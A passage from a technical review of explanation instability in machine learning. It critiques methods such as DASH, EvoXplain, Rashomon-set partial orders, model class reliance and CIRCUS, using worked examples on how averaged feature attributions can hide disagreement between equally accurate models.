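Averaging would not remove a mistake that the networks share, such as recognising boats by the water, although comparing the averaged map with an outline of the boat would expose it. Li and colleagues note that their images contain one main object each, and they show an example with several objects where the consensus and the outlines may not match. They also included only networks that perform well, so it is less surprising that accurate networks resemble the consensus.

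They tested whether the results depend on which networks are in the committee by scoring 16 ResNets with 20 different committees. The scores correlated at 0.96 on average with those from the full committee. But every committee contained the same 16 ResNets and only 10 to 20 other networks, so 44% to 62% of each committee was the same every time.

### Stability as a property of model and method together

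Combining methods also affects what researchers can claim about a model. In the position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. To exclude changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

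The two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each whole feature map one weight. The table shows the Jaccard index between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means no change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
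| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

Only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so this is not the complete reversal of the ranking that Elangovan and Ting describe. The swap still shows that a stability ranking can depend on the method. Its cause is less clear, because the Jaccard index rises with the size of the highlighted area. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image have an index of about 0.67, compared with 0.14 if each covers 25%. Grad-CAM++ may therefore give InceptionV3 a lower score partly because it highlights a smaller area. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so some of the movement in the maps may accurately reflect those changes.

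The paper objects to combining methods that disagree, because a hospital can't tell from a composite score which result to act on. InceptionV3 ranks first on the average in the last column, but the average doesn't show that its lead depends on LayerCAM. A hospital that can't choose between the methods could compare the networks by their worse scores, which favours DenseNet201. Elangovan and Ting recommend choosing networks that are stable under several methods, with DenseNet201 as their example. That advice is based on three networks and two closely related methods. The spread they report is between images, so it is unclear whether DenseNet201 would keep its advantage after retraining with another seed.

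*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This does not help explain a model already in use. Agreement also does not establish accuracy, since two methods can agree because they fail in the same way.

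## What one average can hide about disagreeing models

Suppose a hospital runs two laboratory tests, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that measure the same substance and almost always agree. Each has an average result of 0. The hospital trains many equally accurate models to predict a patient's risk from the two results. In a "shared" population of models, every model computes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. In a "split" population, half of the models compute $x_1$ and half compute $x_2$. Each model's gradient is its pair of weights, so the average attribution over the models is (0.5, 0.5) in both populations.

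The hospital then stops running the second test, and its software fills in the average value, 0. The table shows the effect on a patient for whom both tests would have read 1.

| | Shared population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Risk score with both tests | 1 for every model | 1 for every model |
| Risk score without the second test | 0.5 for every model | 1 for half the models, 0 for the other half |
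| Mean squared change in the score | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average attribution suggests that losing the second test would halve the score. This holds for every model in the shared population but for none in the split population. There, the hospital could switch to a model that uses only the first test and lose nothing, but the average does not show that such a model exists.

The difference matters only to people who use or study individual models. A hospital that deploys the averaged model gets the same function, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, from either population. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the average attribution describes that function exactly.

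The average can be precise even when the population is split. With 100 models from the split population, each average score has a standard error of only 0.05, so two teams that each train 100 models will report nearly the same average. The standard deviation across models, 0.5, shows that the models disagree, but not how. A third population with weights $w$ and $1-w$, where $w$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, has the same means and standard deviations as the split population. But about 38% of its models have a $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with none in the split population.

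### How equally good models come to differ

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in detail for averaging. They are independent researchers, and the manuscript, dated May 2026, names no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed. The paper is about how important each feature is over a whole dataset, usually measured as the feature's average absolute SHAP value over the test rows.

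The paper explains how a split can arise in gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are strongly correlated, whichever one the first tree uses takes much of the signal they share, and later trees have less reason to use the other. Random choices in training, such as which rows each tree sees, decide which feature goes first. For a correlation of $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues derive that the importance of the first feature exceeds that of the second by a factor of

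$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the simple theory predicts a 5.3-fold imbalance. In simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth.

Random forests train each tree separately, so the imbalance shrinks as trees are added, and a population of large forests should resemble the shared population. Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some weights to zero, tends to keep one of several near-duplicate features, which produces something like the split population. Caraker and colleagues overstate this when they claim that Lasso keeps exactly one feature at any positive correlation. Lasso gives equal weights to two standardised features that are equally correlated with the outcome, unless the features are identical.

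The order of two highly correlated features can be unstable when they are about equally important, but stable when one is much more important. On a dataset of 569 breast tumours, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance (0.940 and 0.901). Their order had a flip rate of 48% across seeds, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. On data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped, because age was about three times as important.

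### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in some order. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.

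No feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful when equally good models disagree about the order of two features. Suppose one model scores feature A above feature B, and an equally good model scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's scores, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

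The argument is correct and follows almost directly from the definitions, since one list cannot match two opposite lists. Caraker and colleagues also verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them.

A pair of features meets the theorem's condition whether one model in a thousand orders it differently or half of them do, so the theorem does not show that instability is common or severe. The paper's description of ranking correlated features as "a coin flip" requires a stronger assumption, that the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the roles of two such features in a model then reverses their ranking without changing the expected loss, and a training method with no built-in preference produces both rankings equally often.

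The theorem also matters little when the goal is to explain one deployed model. The ranking then doesn't have to fit models that the bank or hospital never used, so it can be both faithful and complete.

### What a tie is faithful to

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which gives up completeness. It trains $M$ models, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports interchangeable features as tied. They call the result a population-level explanation, meaning an account of what a class of models learns. In the first section's terms, its target is the training procedure.

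DASH reports a tie between the hospital's two tests in both populations. The tie describes every model in the shared population, but each model in the split population uses one test and ignores the other. The tie accurately reflects the average importance over all the models that training could produce, but a reader can't infer from it how any one model works.

DASH may not be faithful to the averaged model either, because it averages absolute SHAP values, which stay large even where the individual models' opposite effects cancel in the averaged model.

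According to the paper, DASH has zero unfaithfulness for interchangeable features. The paper defines unfaithfulness as the probability that a method ranks two features in the opposite order from a randomly chosen model. DASH ties interchangeable features, so there is no order for a model to reverse. A method that tied all features would also have zero unfaithfulness.

Caraker and colleagues apply DASH to the letters in which American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 boosted models. The main reason depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, whereas with DASH each applicant's main reason was always the same. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because if DASH averaged all 25 models, it produced only one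 set of reasons per applicant and there was no second set to compare it with.

A stable letter can also be inaccurate. In a related example, the paper suggests that the letter name income and debt-to-income ratio as joint main factors. If the lender's model relied almost entirely on income, that letter would give the applicant a wrong account of the decision, even though it would stay the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues do recommend reporting the deployed model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, when someone needs to know how that model ranks correlated features.

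They also claim that every method is either faithful and complete but unstable, or an ensemble method that reports ties. But their proof covers only methods that output a single fixed ranking, which excludes confidence intervals, probabilities and sets of rankings. The statement "half of the models use only the first test and half use only the second" therefore belongs to neither family. It is stable and accurate about the population of models, and it contains information that a tie leaves out.

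### Where the ties come from

The proof that DASH gives interchangeable features exactly equal scores requires a balanced ensemble, in which each feature is favoured in equally many models. Random seeds rarely produce one. With two features and the paper's recommended 25 models, exact balance is impossible because 25 is odd.

In practice, a statistical test decides which features are tied. For two features, let $\bar D$ be the average difference between their importances over the $M$ models, and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference. The test statistic is

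$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

and DASH reports a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96. This test only asks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. It does not ask whether the models agree.

Suppose 60 of 100 models use only the first test and 40 use only the second, so the difference is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The average difference is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.98, and $Z$ is 2.03. DASH would therefore rank the first test above the second, although 40 models ignore the first test. With 50 models in the same proportions, $Z$ would be 1.43 and DASH would report a tie. Whether DASH reports a tie or a ranking thus depends on the number of models, even if the disagreement among them stays the same.

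The median also hides this disagreement. Caraker and colleagues suggest using it when some models may be corrupted, although it needs about 57% more models than the mean for the same precision if the scores follow a normal distribution. In an evenly split population, one extra model determines whether the median importance of a test is close to 0 or close to 1. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation fails for scores with two peaks, which they expect from Lasso. For such scores, they recommend reporting the share of models in the minority, which is 40% for the 60 and 40 models above.

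### How many models the average needs

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the average importances of two features, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference across models. The average over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If it is roughly normal, it puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this probability to be at most 5%, the quantity $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ has to be at least 1.645, which gives

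$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the noise is twice the gap, the requirement is $2.71 \times 4$, or 11 models. If the noise is five times the gap, the requirement is 68 models. If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough, because their average is still equally likely to put either feature first.

This makes one of the paper's experiments hard to interpret as support for ties. On simulated data with groups of five correlated features, the order of two features in a group flipped 16 to 19% of the time with single models and 3 to 4% with DASH on 25 models. DASH ranked all 40 pairs and reported no ties. Averaging could not have reduced the flips if the features had been interchangeable, so some must have had a consistent advantage. That advantage may have come from the training sample, because averaging would not remove a chance advantage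 in the rows that all the models share.

Caraker and colleagues recommend estimating the gap $\Delta$ and the noise $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models, which is too few to be reliable. If the noise is twice the gap, the correct number of models is 11, and the gap estimated from the pilot has a standard error of $0.89\Delta$. A pilot that overestimates the gap by one standard error gives a requirement of 4 models, and one that underestimates it by one standard error gives about 970.

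In the breast tumour data, the gap between worst perimeter and worst area is about 0.15 of the noise, so the formula requires about 120 models. The reported flip rate was 45% for single models, 30% for averages of 25, and zero for averages of 50. The rate fell to zero because the team had only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same ones. By the paper's formula, an average of 50 new models would still put the two features in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

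### Instability in 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 boosted models with different seeds and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

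The figure shows that order flips are common somewhere in a dataset, but not that the most important features are usually unstable, because a flip between two negligible features counts as much as a flip at the top of the list. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest. Part of this difference is expected, since datasets with more features have more pairs that could flip.

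Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because with 20 models a pair with a true flip rate of 10% crosses the threshold only a third of the time. But by their own calculation, a fairly stable pair, with a true flip rate of 5%, also crosses it by chance 7.5% of the time. With 30 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. The survey could therefore overstate or understate the share of unstable datasets. On eight of the datasets, the share varied between 50% and 75% when the depth, number and learning rate of the trees were changed.

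Some of the reported instability also comes from differences in the test data. In the main breast tumour experiment, each seed had its own training-test split, and 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. With a fixed split and only the seed varying, the number fell to 102.

Explainer noise, by contrast, was small on that dataset. Across 20 neural networks, 380 pairs were unstable, compared with 47 across 20 explanations of one network, each using a different sample of 50 background rows. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that the model seed matters more than the explainer seed on small datasets.

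### An average between two groups of explanations

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, makes the opposite case, that averaging can produce a "ghost explanation" that no model in the population has. The EvoXplain procedure looks for separate groups of explanations before anyone averages them:

1. Train many models on the same data, and compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value for every model.
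2. Normalise the resulting vectors so that only the relative importance of the features matters.
3. Divide the vectors into two or more groups with the K-means algorithm.
4. For each number of groups, compute the silhouette score, which compares the distances within groups with the distances between them and is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups.
5. Keep the grouping with the highest score if the score is at least 0.25, and otherwise conclude that there is only one group.

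The main experiment divided the same 569 breast tumours into training and test data in ten ways and trained 1,000 logistic regressions for each division. The models differed in the setting $C$, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, with larger values meaning less regularisation. In one division, the procedure found two groups, of 663 and 337 models, with a silhouette score of 0.776. Both groups had an accuracy of about 96%, but one put more weight on measurements of tumour size and the other on shape and variability. The average explanation lay between the two groups, where there were few individual models' explanations.

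The other nine divisions also gave two groups, as did all ten divisions of the COMPAS data. Bensmail concludes that analysts should report the groups and their sizes instead of an average. The paper declares that Bensmail has a provisional patent filing on EvoXplain.

### Whether the groups are real

The groups disappeared when Bensmail fixed $C$ at 1, as expected, because the solver is deterministic and returns the same model all 1,000 times when the data and $C$ stay the same. The experiment therefore measures the effect of $C$, without any training noise. The group sizes, 663 and 337, depend on how often the analyst chose each value of $C$ and don't show how often training would reach each explanation.

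It is also doubtful that all these models are equally good, because models with similar accuracy can give different probabilities. In another split of the data, a representative model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 0.72 probability of cancer, while its counterpart gave it 0.04. Defining the Rashomon set by loss, as in the first section, might exclude some of the most and least regularised models.

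The normalisation can create two groups by itself. According to one description in the paper, it subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from each explanation $e_r$ and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\hat e_r = \frac{e_r - \mu}{\|e_r - \mu\|}.$$

Suppose four models give a single feature scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Subtracting the average, 0.5, and dividing each result by its absolute value gives −1, −1, +1 and +1, so scores that were spread fairly evenly now form two separate groups. With many features, roughly the same thing happens if the explanations vary mostly along one line, as they would when a single setting changes. In one COMPAS division, one direction accounted for 79% of the variance in the plotted explanations. Normalisation also always leaves the average in an empty region, because it moves the average to the origin and every explanation to distance 1 from it.

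Elsewhere, the paper mentions only the rescaling, so it is unclear whether the published groups are based on centred vectors. Even without centring, K-means and the silhouette score can find groups in a single cloud. If points are spread evenly along a line and K-means cuts the line in the middle, the silhouette score is 0.63, far above the threshold of 0.25. A more informative check would simulate one elongated cloud with the same average and spread as the real explanations, run the same procedure on it, and compare the scores.

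The reported values of $C$ are harder to account for. If the solver is deterministic and the explanation changes smoothly with $C$, the two groups should occupy different ranges of $C$. Yet in every division, both groups covered almost the whole range. $C$ had a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 20.6 in the group of 663, and 12.2 and 21.3 in the group of 337. Values drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100 would have a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 20.6. Each group therefore looks like a random sample of all the settings, as if $C$ had nothing to do with the explanation.

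Bensmail interprets this overlap as evidence that models with the same settings can have different explanations. But that can't happen with a deterministic solver and fixed data, as the experiment with $C = 1$ confirms. Two of the paper's figure captions also conflict, since one describes the values of $C$ as interleaved along the curve of explanations and the other describes them as varying smoothly along it.

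The description of the settings is inconsistent too. According to the paper, the runs cycle through a fixed grid of values, so the largest $C$ should be the same every time, but it was 97.1 in one division and 99.9 in another. If the recorded settings were matched to the wrong explanations, perhaps because parallel runs were merged in the wrong order, that would explain the overlap, but this is a guess.

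The experiment with random forests is closer to a test of training noise, because training a forest is random even with fixed settings. Bensmail reports two partly overlapping regions of explanations on the breast tumour data. However, the runs also varied the number and depth of the trees and the number of features available at each split. That last setting affects how evenly a forest divides importance among correlated features, so varying it could produce different explanations even with a fixed seed.

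The evidence for two distinct groups is therefore weak, but an average can mislead even without them. If the models' explanations lie along a curve, their average generally lies off the curve and so matches no model, even when the explanations form one continuous family. For example, the average of points spread evenly along a semicircular arc of radius 1 lies 0.64 from the centre, while every point lies 1 from the centre.

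### Model classes and predictions

Groups are easier to defend when the analyst can name them in advance, such as the tree models and logistic regressions that Thackshanaramana compared. The paper also argues theoretically that the gap in agreement between model classes persists when features interact in the process that generated the data.

An average over several classes therefore depends on how many models of each class the analyst includes. Suppose the tree models give a feature a score of 0.8 and the logistic regressions give it 0.2. A committee of four tree models and one logistic regression averages 0.68, and a committee with equal numbers averages 0.5. Neither average matches the score from either class. Averaging each class separately would show the difference without a clustering algorithm.

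Separate averages are less useful for neural networks, because their explanations agreed only slightly more with each other than with those of tree models. For individual predictions, Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score, which estimates, without training more models, whether an explanation would hold across model classes. The score can flag a doubtful explanation, but finding out what the other models rely on still requires explaining those models.

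Models can agree in their predictions but not in their attributions, or the reverse, as Brunet and colleagues found, so comparing predictions is not a substitute for comparing attributions. In the split population, all models give the same score to any patient whose two tests agree, but the attributions are (1, 0) for some models and (0, 1) for others. Conversely, the models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 0.3$ have identical gradients and SHAP values but different outputs, which can lead to different decisions near a decision threshold.

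Bensmail's results also show that the predictions of models from different groups can differ by a little or a lot. The procedure found two groups in every division of the breast tumour data. When Bensmail compared a representative model from each group, the largest difference in predicted probability for any patient was about 0.05 in one division and 0.68 in another.

A hospital that monitors only whether its models make the same predictions could therefore go years without noticing that they are split between two tests. The models would start to disagree when the tests stopped agreeing, for instance after a laboratory recalibrated one of them.

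## Reporting only what the models agree on

One can report only the statements that hold for all of a set of equally good models, instead of averaging their explanations. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply this rule to the Rashomon set. They report a feature as raising a prediction only if it does so in every model in the set, and they rank one feature above another only if every model does.

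### Three models and a partial order

Suppose the set contains three models, which score the features A, B and C as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 2.67 | 2 |

All nine scores are positive, so the models agree on every sign. They also agree that A outranks B and C, but B outranks C only in models 1 and 3. The average gives the ranking A, B, C, while the unanimity rule puts A above the other two and leaves B and C unordered. A ranking that may leave some pairs unordered is called a partial order.

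Two features are "unranked" when their order depends on the model, however far apart their average scores are. This differs from the ties that DASH reports, which are between average scores.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial orders also holds in the rankings from existing approaches. For example, if feature A scores higher than feature B in every model, A's average score is also higher. The partial order therefore never contradicts the ranking by average score and only omits some of its relations.

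When features are ranked by the absolute size of their scores, their signs need checking first. Suppose one model scores feature A at 2, another scores it at −2, and both score feature B at 1. Both models rank A above B, but the averaged model scores A at 0 and B at 1, which reverses the ranking. This can't happen if each feature has the same sign in every model.

Statements that all the models agree on also suit more purposes than an average does. If the bank's deployed model belongs to the set, every statement in the partial order is true of it, which an average cannot guarantee. The same holds for the true relationship in the data, provided the model class can represent it. In the terms of Caraker and colleagues' theorem, the partial order gives up completeness, but the rankings it does include are faithful to every model in the set.

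### Computing what every model agrees on

A Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, so nobody can check them one by one, but it is enough to find the extremes. If the minimum of B's score minus C's score over the set is above zero, every model ranks B above C. Laberge and colleagues cover three model classes for which finding these extremes is tractable: additive models, which sum one curve per feature; kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples; and random forests.

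Linear regression, the simplest additive model, shows how this works. Take centred data $X$ with $n$ rows, and let $\hat w$ be the weights with the lowest squared loss. The loss of any other weights $w$ is

$$L(w) = L(\hat w) + (w-\hat w)^\top \Sigma\,(w-\hat w), \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X.$$

The models within $\epsilon$ of the best therefore fill an ellipsoid around $\hat w$. SHAP scores of a linear model are linear in the weights, and so are differences between them, so each can be written as $a^\top w$ for some vector $a$. Over the ellipsoid, this quantity ranges across

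$$a^\top \hat w \;\pm\; \sqrt{\epsilon\; a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}.$$

The models agree on the sign of a score, or on the order of two positive scores, exactly when this interval excludes zero. Kernel ridge regression and additive models built from fixed curves also have a loss that is quadratic in their coefficients, so the same formula works for them with more coefficients.

A random forest needs another approach because its trees' outputs jump between values. The analyst can train a large pool of trees and consider every forest that uses at least $m$ of them. A forest's SHAP score is the average of its trees' scores, so sorting the pool and averaging the $m$ lowest scores gives the lowest possible score. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 trees score B one point above C and 300 score it one point below. Even the least favourable forest of more than 600 trees has more than 300 trees that score B higher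 and only 300 that score it lower, so all these forests rank B above C. If forests of 600 trees or fewer also count, the two features are unranked. The analyst must also check how badly the worst of these forests predicts, because a smaller $m$ admits worse forests.

### What the tolerance allows one to say

Suppose the hospital's two laboratory tests each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the best linear model gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows how the tolerance affects the range of SHAP scores for a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both tests.

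| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | First test | Second test | First minus second | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.63 | −0.25 to 0.65 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 to 1.11 | −0.11 to 0.91 | −0.80 to 1.20 | 0.77 to 1.23 |

When the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero, the set contains only the best model, so the ranking is complete. The models no longer all agree on the order of the tests once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.002, which is 0.2% of the loss if the best model has a mean squared error of 1. They no longer all agree on the sign of the second test at about 0.03. Raising the tolerance can only remove statements that all the models agree on, because it only adds models to the set.

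The last column shows that the models can agree on a group of features even when they disagree on the individual features in it. The combined score stays positive until the tolerance reaches 0.95. If a hospital reports that "high results on these two tests raised the risk score", that statement is true of every acceptable model. It omits only how the credit divides between the two tests, which can't be determined from the data.

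Choosing a tolerance requires judgment. One defensible choice is the smallest difference in loss that the test data can detect, since models closer than that are indistinguishable in practice. Domain knowledge can also shrink the set of models. At a tolerance of 0.05, the set includes models in which a higher result on the second test lowers the risk. If clinicians rule out that relationship, the remaining models agree on the sign again.

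Laberge and colleagues present one use case for each of their three model classes and conclude that partial orders give consistent interpretations of both single predictions and whole models. That conclusion holds at the tolerances they chose, but the table above shows how quickly a ranking can disappear when the tolerance changes.

### The range of a feature's importance

Unanimity gives a yes or a no. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report how much the models' importance scores differ. They measure how far one model $f$ relies on a feature by the ratio

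$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

The denominator is the model's expected loss, and the numerator is the same loss after shuffling the feature's values across rows, as in permutation importance. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if the model's prediction rises with a feature that actually lowers the outcome.

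Model class reliance is the interval from the smallest to the largest ratio in the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R_\epsilon}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R_\epsilon}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big].$$

Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance from a reference model that the analyst chooses in advance. This model need not be the best one, and could be a flowchart that an emergency department already uses.

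In the hospital example, suppose the two tests are identical with variance 1, the outcome equals the test result plus noise of variance 1, and the models are $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ with $w$ between 0 and 1. Every model has a loss of 1. Scrambling the first test raises the loss to $1 + 2w^2$, which ranges from 1 to 3 across the models, and the second test has the same range. The model with $w = 0$ ignores the first test and is as good as the others, which the average attribution of (0.5, 0.5) does not show. Scrambling both tests together triples the loss of every model, so every good model relies on the pair.

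Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they fitted a flexible class of kernel models to its scores and estimated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race, sex or unmeasured proxies for them. They concluded that these are probably not the dominant factors in the score. The inference requires the class to contain at least one accurate imitation that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. This assumption is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody can verify it without access to the model.

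A range computed over a whole population can miss a feature that matters only for some people. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* therefore searches for a region in which the behaviour of the model or the data is stable, then computes model class reliance in a neighbourhood of one input. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this method captured local patterns that global measures missed.

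### Distributions and bands

A range depends only on the two most extreme models, so it doesn't show how the others are distributed between them. The hospital's range would be 1 to 3 whether half of the models used only one test and half used only the other, or all but two models weighted the tests equally.

The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2023, reports the whole spread. The procedure resamples the dataset many times, finds the Rashomon set for each resampled dataset $D_b$, and computes the importance $\phi_j(f)$ of feature $j$ in every model. For each value $k$, it then averages the share of models whose importance is at most $k$:

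$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\#\{f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon(D_b) : \phi_j(f) \le k\}}{\#\mathcal R_\epsilon(D_b)}\right].$$

The distribution of the first test's importance would have spikes at 1 and 3 for the split population and a single spike at 1.5 for the shared population. Resampling also captures the influence of the particular dataset, which averaging over seeds does not address.

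However, the shares depend on how the analyst counts models. If several decision trees make the same predictions with their splits in a different order, counting each tree separately gives those predictions extra weight. The method also requires a list of all near-optimal models, which is feasible for small decision trees but not for most other model classes.

Cavus and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to partial dependence curves. To build their Rashomon partial dependence profile, they average the curves of the near-optimal models found by an automated model search and draw a confidence band around the average. On most of 35 regression datasets, the band covered less than 70% of the best model's curve.

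That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a confidence band for an average narrows as the number of models grows, even if the models differ as much as before. With 100 models, a 95% band extends only about 0.2 standard deviations to each side, so it would contain about 16% of the individual curves at any point if they vary normally. To judge how much the models disagree, a reader needs the spread of the individual curves, such as the range of the middle 90%.

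### Inclusion frequencies for one model's graph

All these reports vary the model, but analysts make other choices, such as how to clean the data or which explanation method to use. Yu and Kumbier's 2020 article "Veridical data science" states a general stability principle, that analysts should perturb every reasonable choice in the analysis, discard the versions that predict poorly, and report the conclusions that hold across the remaining versions. Using a Rashomon set applies this principle to the choice of model.

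*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the principle to a choice made after training, while the model stays fixed. To study how a language model processes a single prompt, researchers can build an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly features that an auxiliary network learned from the model's activations, and the weight of each edge measures one node's direct effect on another. These graphs are so large that researchers prune them to a small "circuit", which depends on the pruning thresholds they choose.

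Parekh prunes the same graph with $B$ different settings and gives each edge $e$ an inclusion frequency, the share of settings under which it survives:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big].$$

Here $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that remain under setting $b$. An edge that remains under every setting belongs to the core. An edge that remains under at least half of the settings, but not all, is contingent, and the rest count as noise. A unanimity rule would discard the contingent edges, even though the settings partly agree on them.

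If each setting is stricter than the one before, the edges common to all of them are just the edges of the strictest setting. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three nested settings on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. He therefore paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

With nine such settings, the core retained 81% of the graph's influence on Gemma-2-2B and 89% on Llama-3.2-1B. Cores contained about a fortieth of the edges that survived under at least one setting. On 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the core retained more influence than the same number of edges chosen for having the highest influence scores.

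That comparison is puzzling because Parekh defines retained influence as a sum of absolute edge weights, so no set of edges can retain more influence than the same number of edges with the largest absolute weights. The baseline must have ranked the edges by some other quantity. The core retained more influence than random edges on only 37 of the 50 prompts.

An intervention gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's features with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random features, and 1.6 for features with matching influence. Replacing all features that survived under any setting gave a shift of 34.2.

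Parekh notes that the frequencies hold only for the chosen family of thresholds. A different auxiliary network might also produce a different graph, and the prompts were short factual questions. Within those limits, the method suits its target, because the model is fixed and the analyst chooses the thresholds.

### The cost of unanimity

A unanimity rule drops a statement whether one model in a thousand disagrees with it or 500 do. When many features are correlated, this may leave little to report beyond the signs of the attributions for a few strong features.

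Requiring only a majority of models to agree can also produce comparisons that contradict each other. Suppose three models rank the features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking fits all three majority comparisons. Unanimous comparisons can't conflict this way, because each model's own ranking would have to contain the same conflict. A report based on majorities should therefore give the share of models behind each comparison instead of combining the comparisons into a ranking.

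For deep networks, the set cannot currently be computed. Fisher and colleagues say that computing the range is an open problem for any model class in which minimising the loss is still an open problem, and they give neural networks as an example. In practice, people use a sample of retrained networks, which can miss models that disagree with the rest. If 5% of the models that training could produce rank C above B, a sample of 20 contains none of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. It takes 59 models to reduce this probability below 5%.

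Li, Barnard and Deng, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, propose deliberately searching for models whose attributions disagree. They argue that a sampler should accept any reference model and loss function and return a small set of valid models with diverse attributions. This is a better way to test a claim that all models agree than training with more random seeds. But a sample chosen for diversity over-represents unusual models, so its proportions don't show how common each explanation is.

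How people interpret such reports is also an open question, since the evaluation of CIRCUS was entirely computational. An applicant could easily take "unranked" to mean "equally important", or assume that a feature missing from the list played no part in the decision. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners often resolved conflicts between explanations by choosing a familiar method, so some readers may ignore the stated uncertainty and look for a single ranking elsewhere.

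### Ensemble margin as a warning sign

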